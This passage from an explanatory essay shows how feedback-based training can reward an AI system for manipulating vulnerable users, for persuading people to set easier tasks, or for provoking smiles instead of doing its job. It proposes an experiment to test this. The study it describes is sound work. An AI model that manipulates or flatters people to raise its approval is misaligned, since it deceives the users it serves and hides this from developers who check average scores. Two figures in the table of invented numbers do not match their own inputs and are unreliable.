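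A small calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80 per cent of honest answers and 30 per cent of manipulative ones, while vulnerable users approve of 60 per cent of honest answers and every manipulative one. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 79.6% |
| Manipulates everyone | 31.4% |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 80.4% |

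Training favours the last row. A developer who looked at the average would see a slight improvement, and one who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't measure how often real products manipulate people, and real people may be harder or easier to fool. But it shows that the incentive is strong enough for training to produce these tactics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related danger, that an assistant rewarded for completing whatever task the user sets could gain by persuading people to set easier tasks.

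Facial feedback could create the same incentive, depending on how the machine uses it. The toy car in Arakawa and colleagues' maze received +1 for a happy face, so smiles themselves raised its score. The EMPATHIC taxi uses a smile only as evidence of an object's value, so making the watcher laugh wouldn't raise its score. But a manufacturer could recreate the incentive by testing several versions of a robot and keeping the one that drew the most smiles. This would select for robots that cause smiles, even if no individual robot acted to produce them.

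Williams and Carroll's result is about feedback on text, so it is at most indirect evidence about faces. The face-reading experiments by Veeriah, Arakawa, Li and Cui and their colleagues didn't test whether an agent would learn to provoke smiles instead of doing its job. Researchers could easily test this in Robotaxi by giving the taxi a horn that plays a silly noise, takes up one time step and earns nothing. They would train one taxi to maximize the network's reading of the watcher's face, and another to use the face only to estimate the value of the objects, as in the original study. If the first taxi honks more and collects fewer passengers than the second, it has learned to provoke smiles at the watcher's expense.
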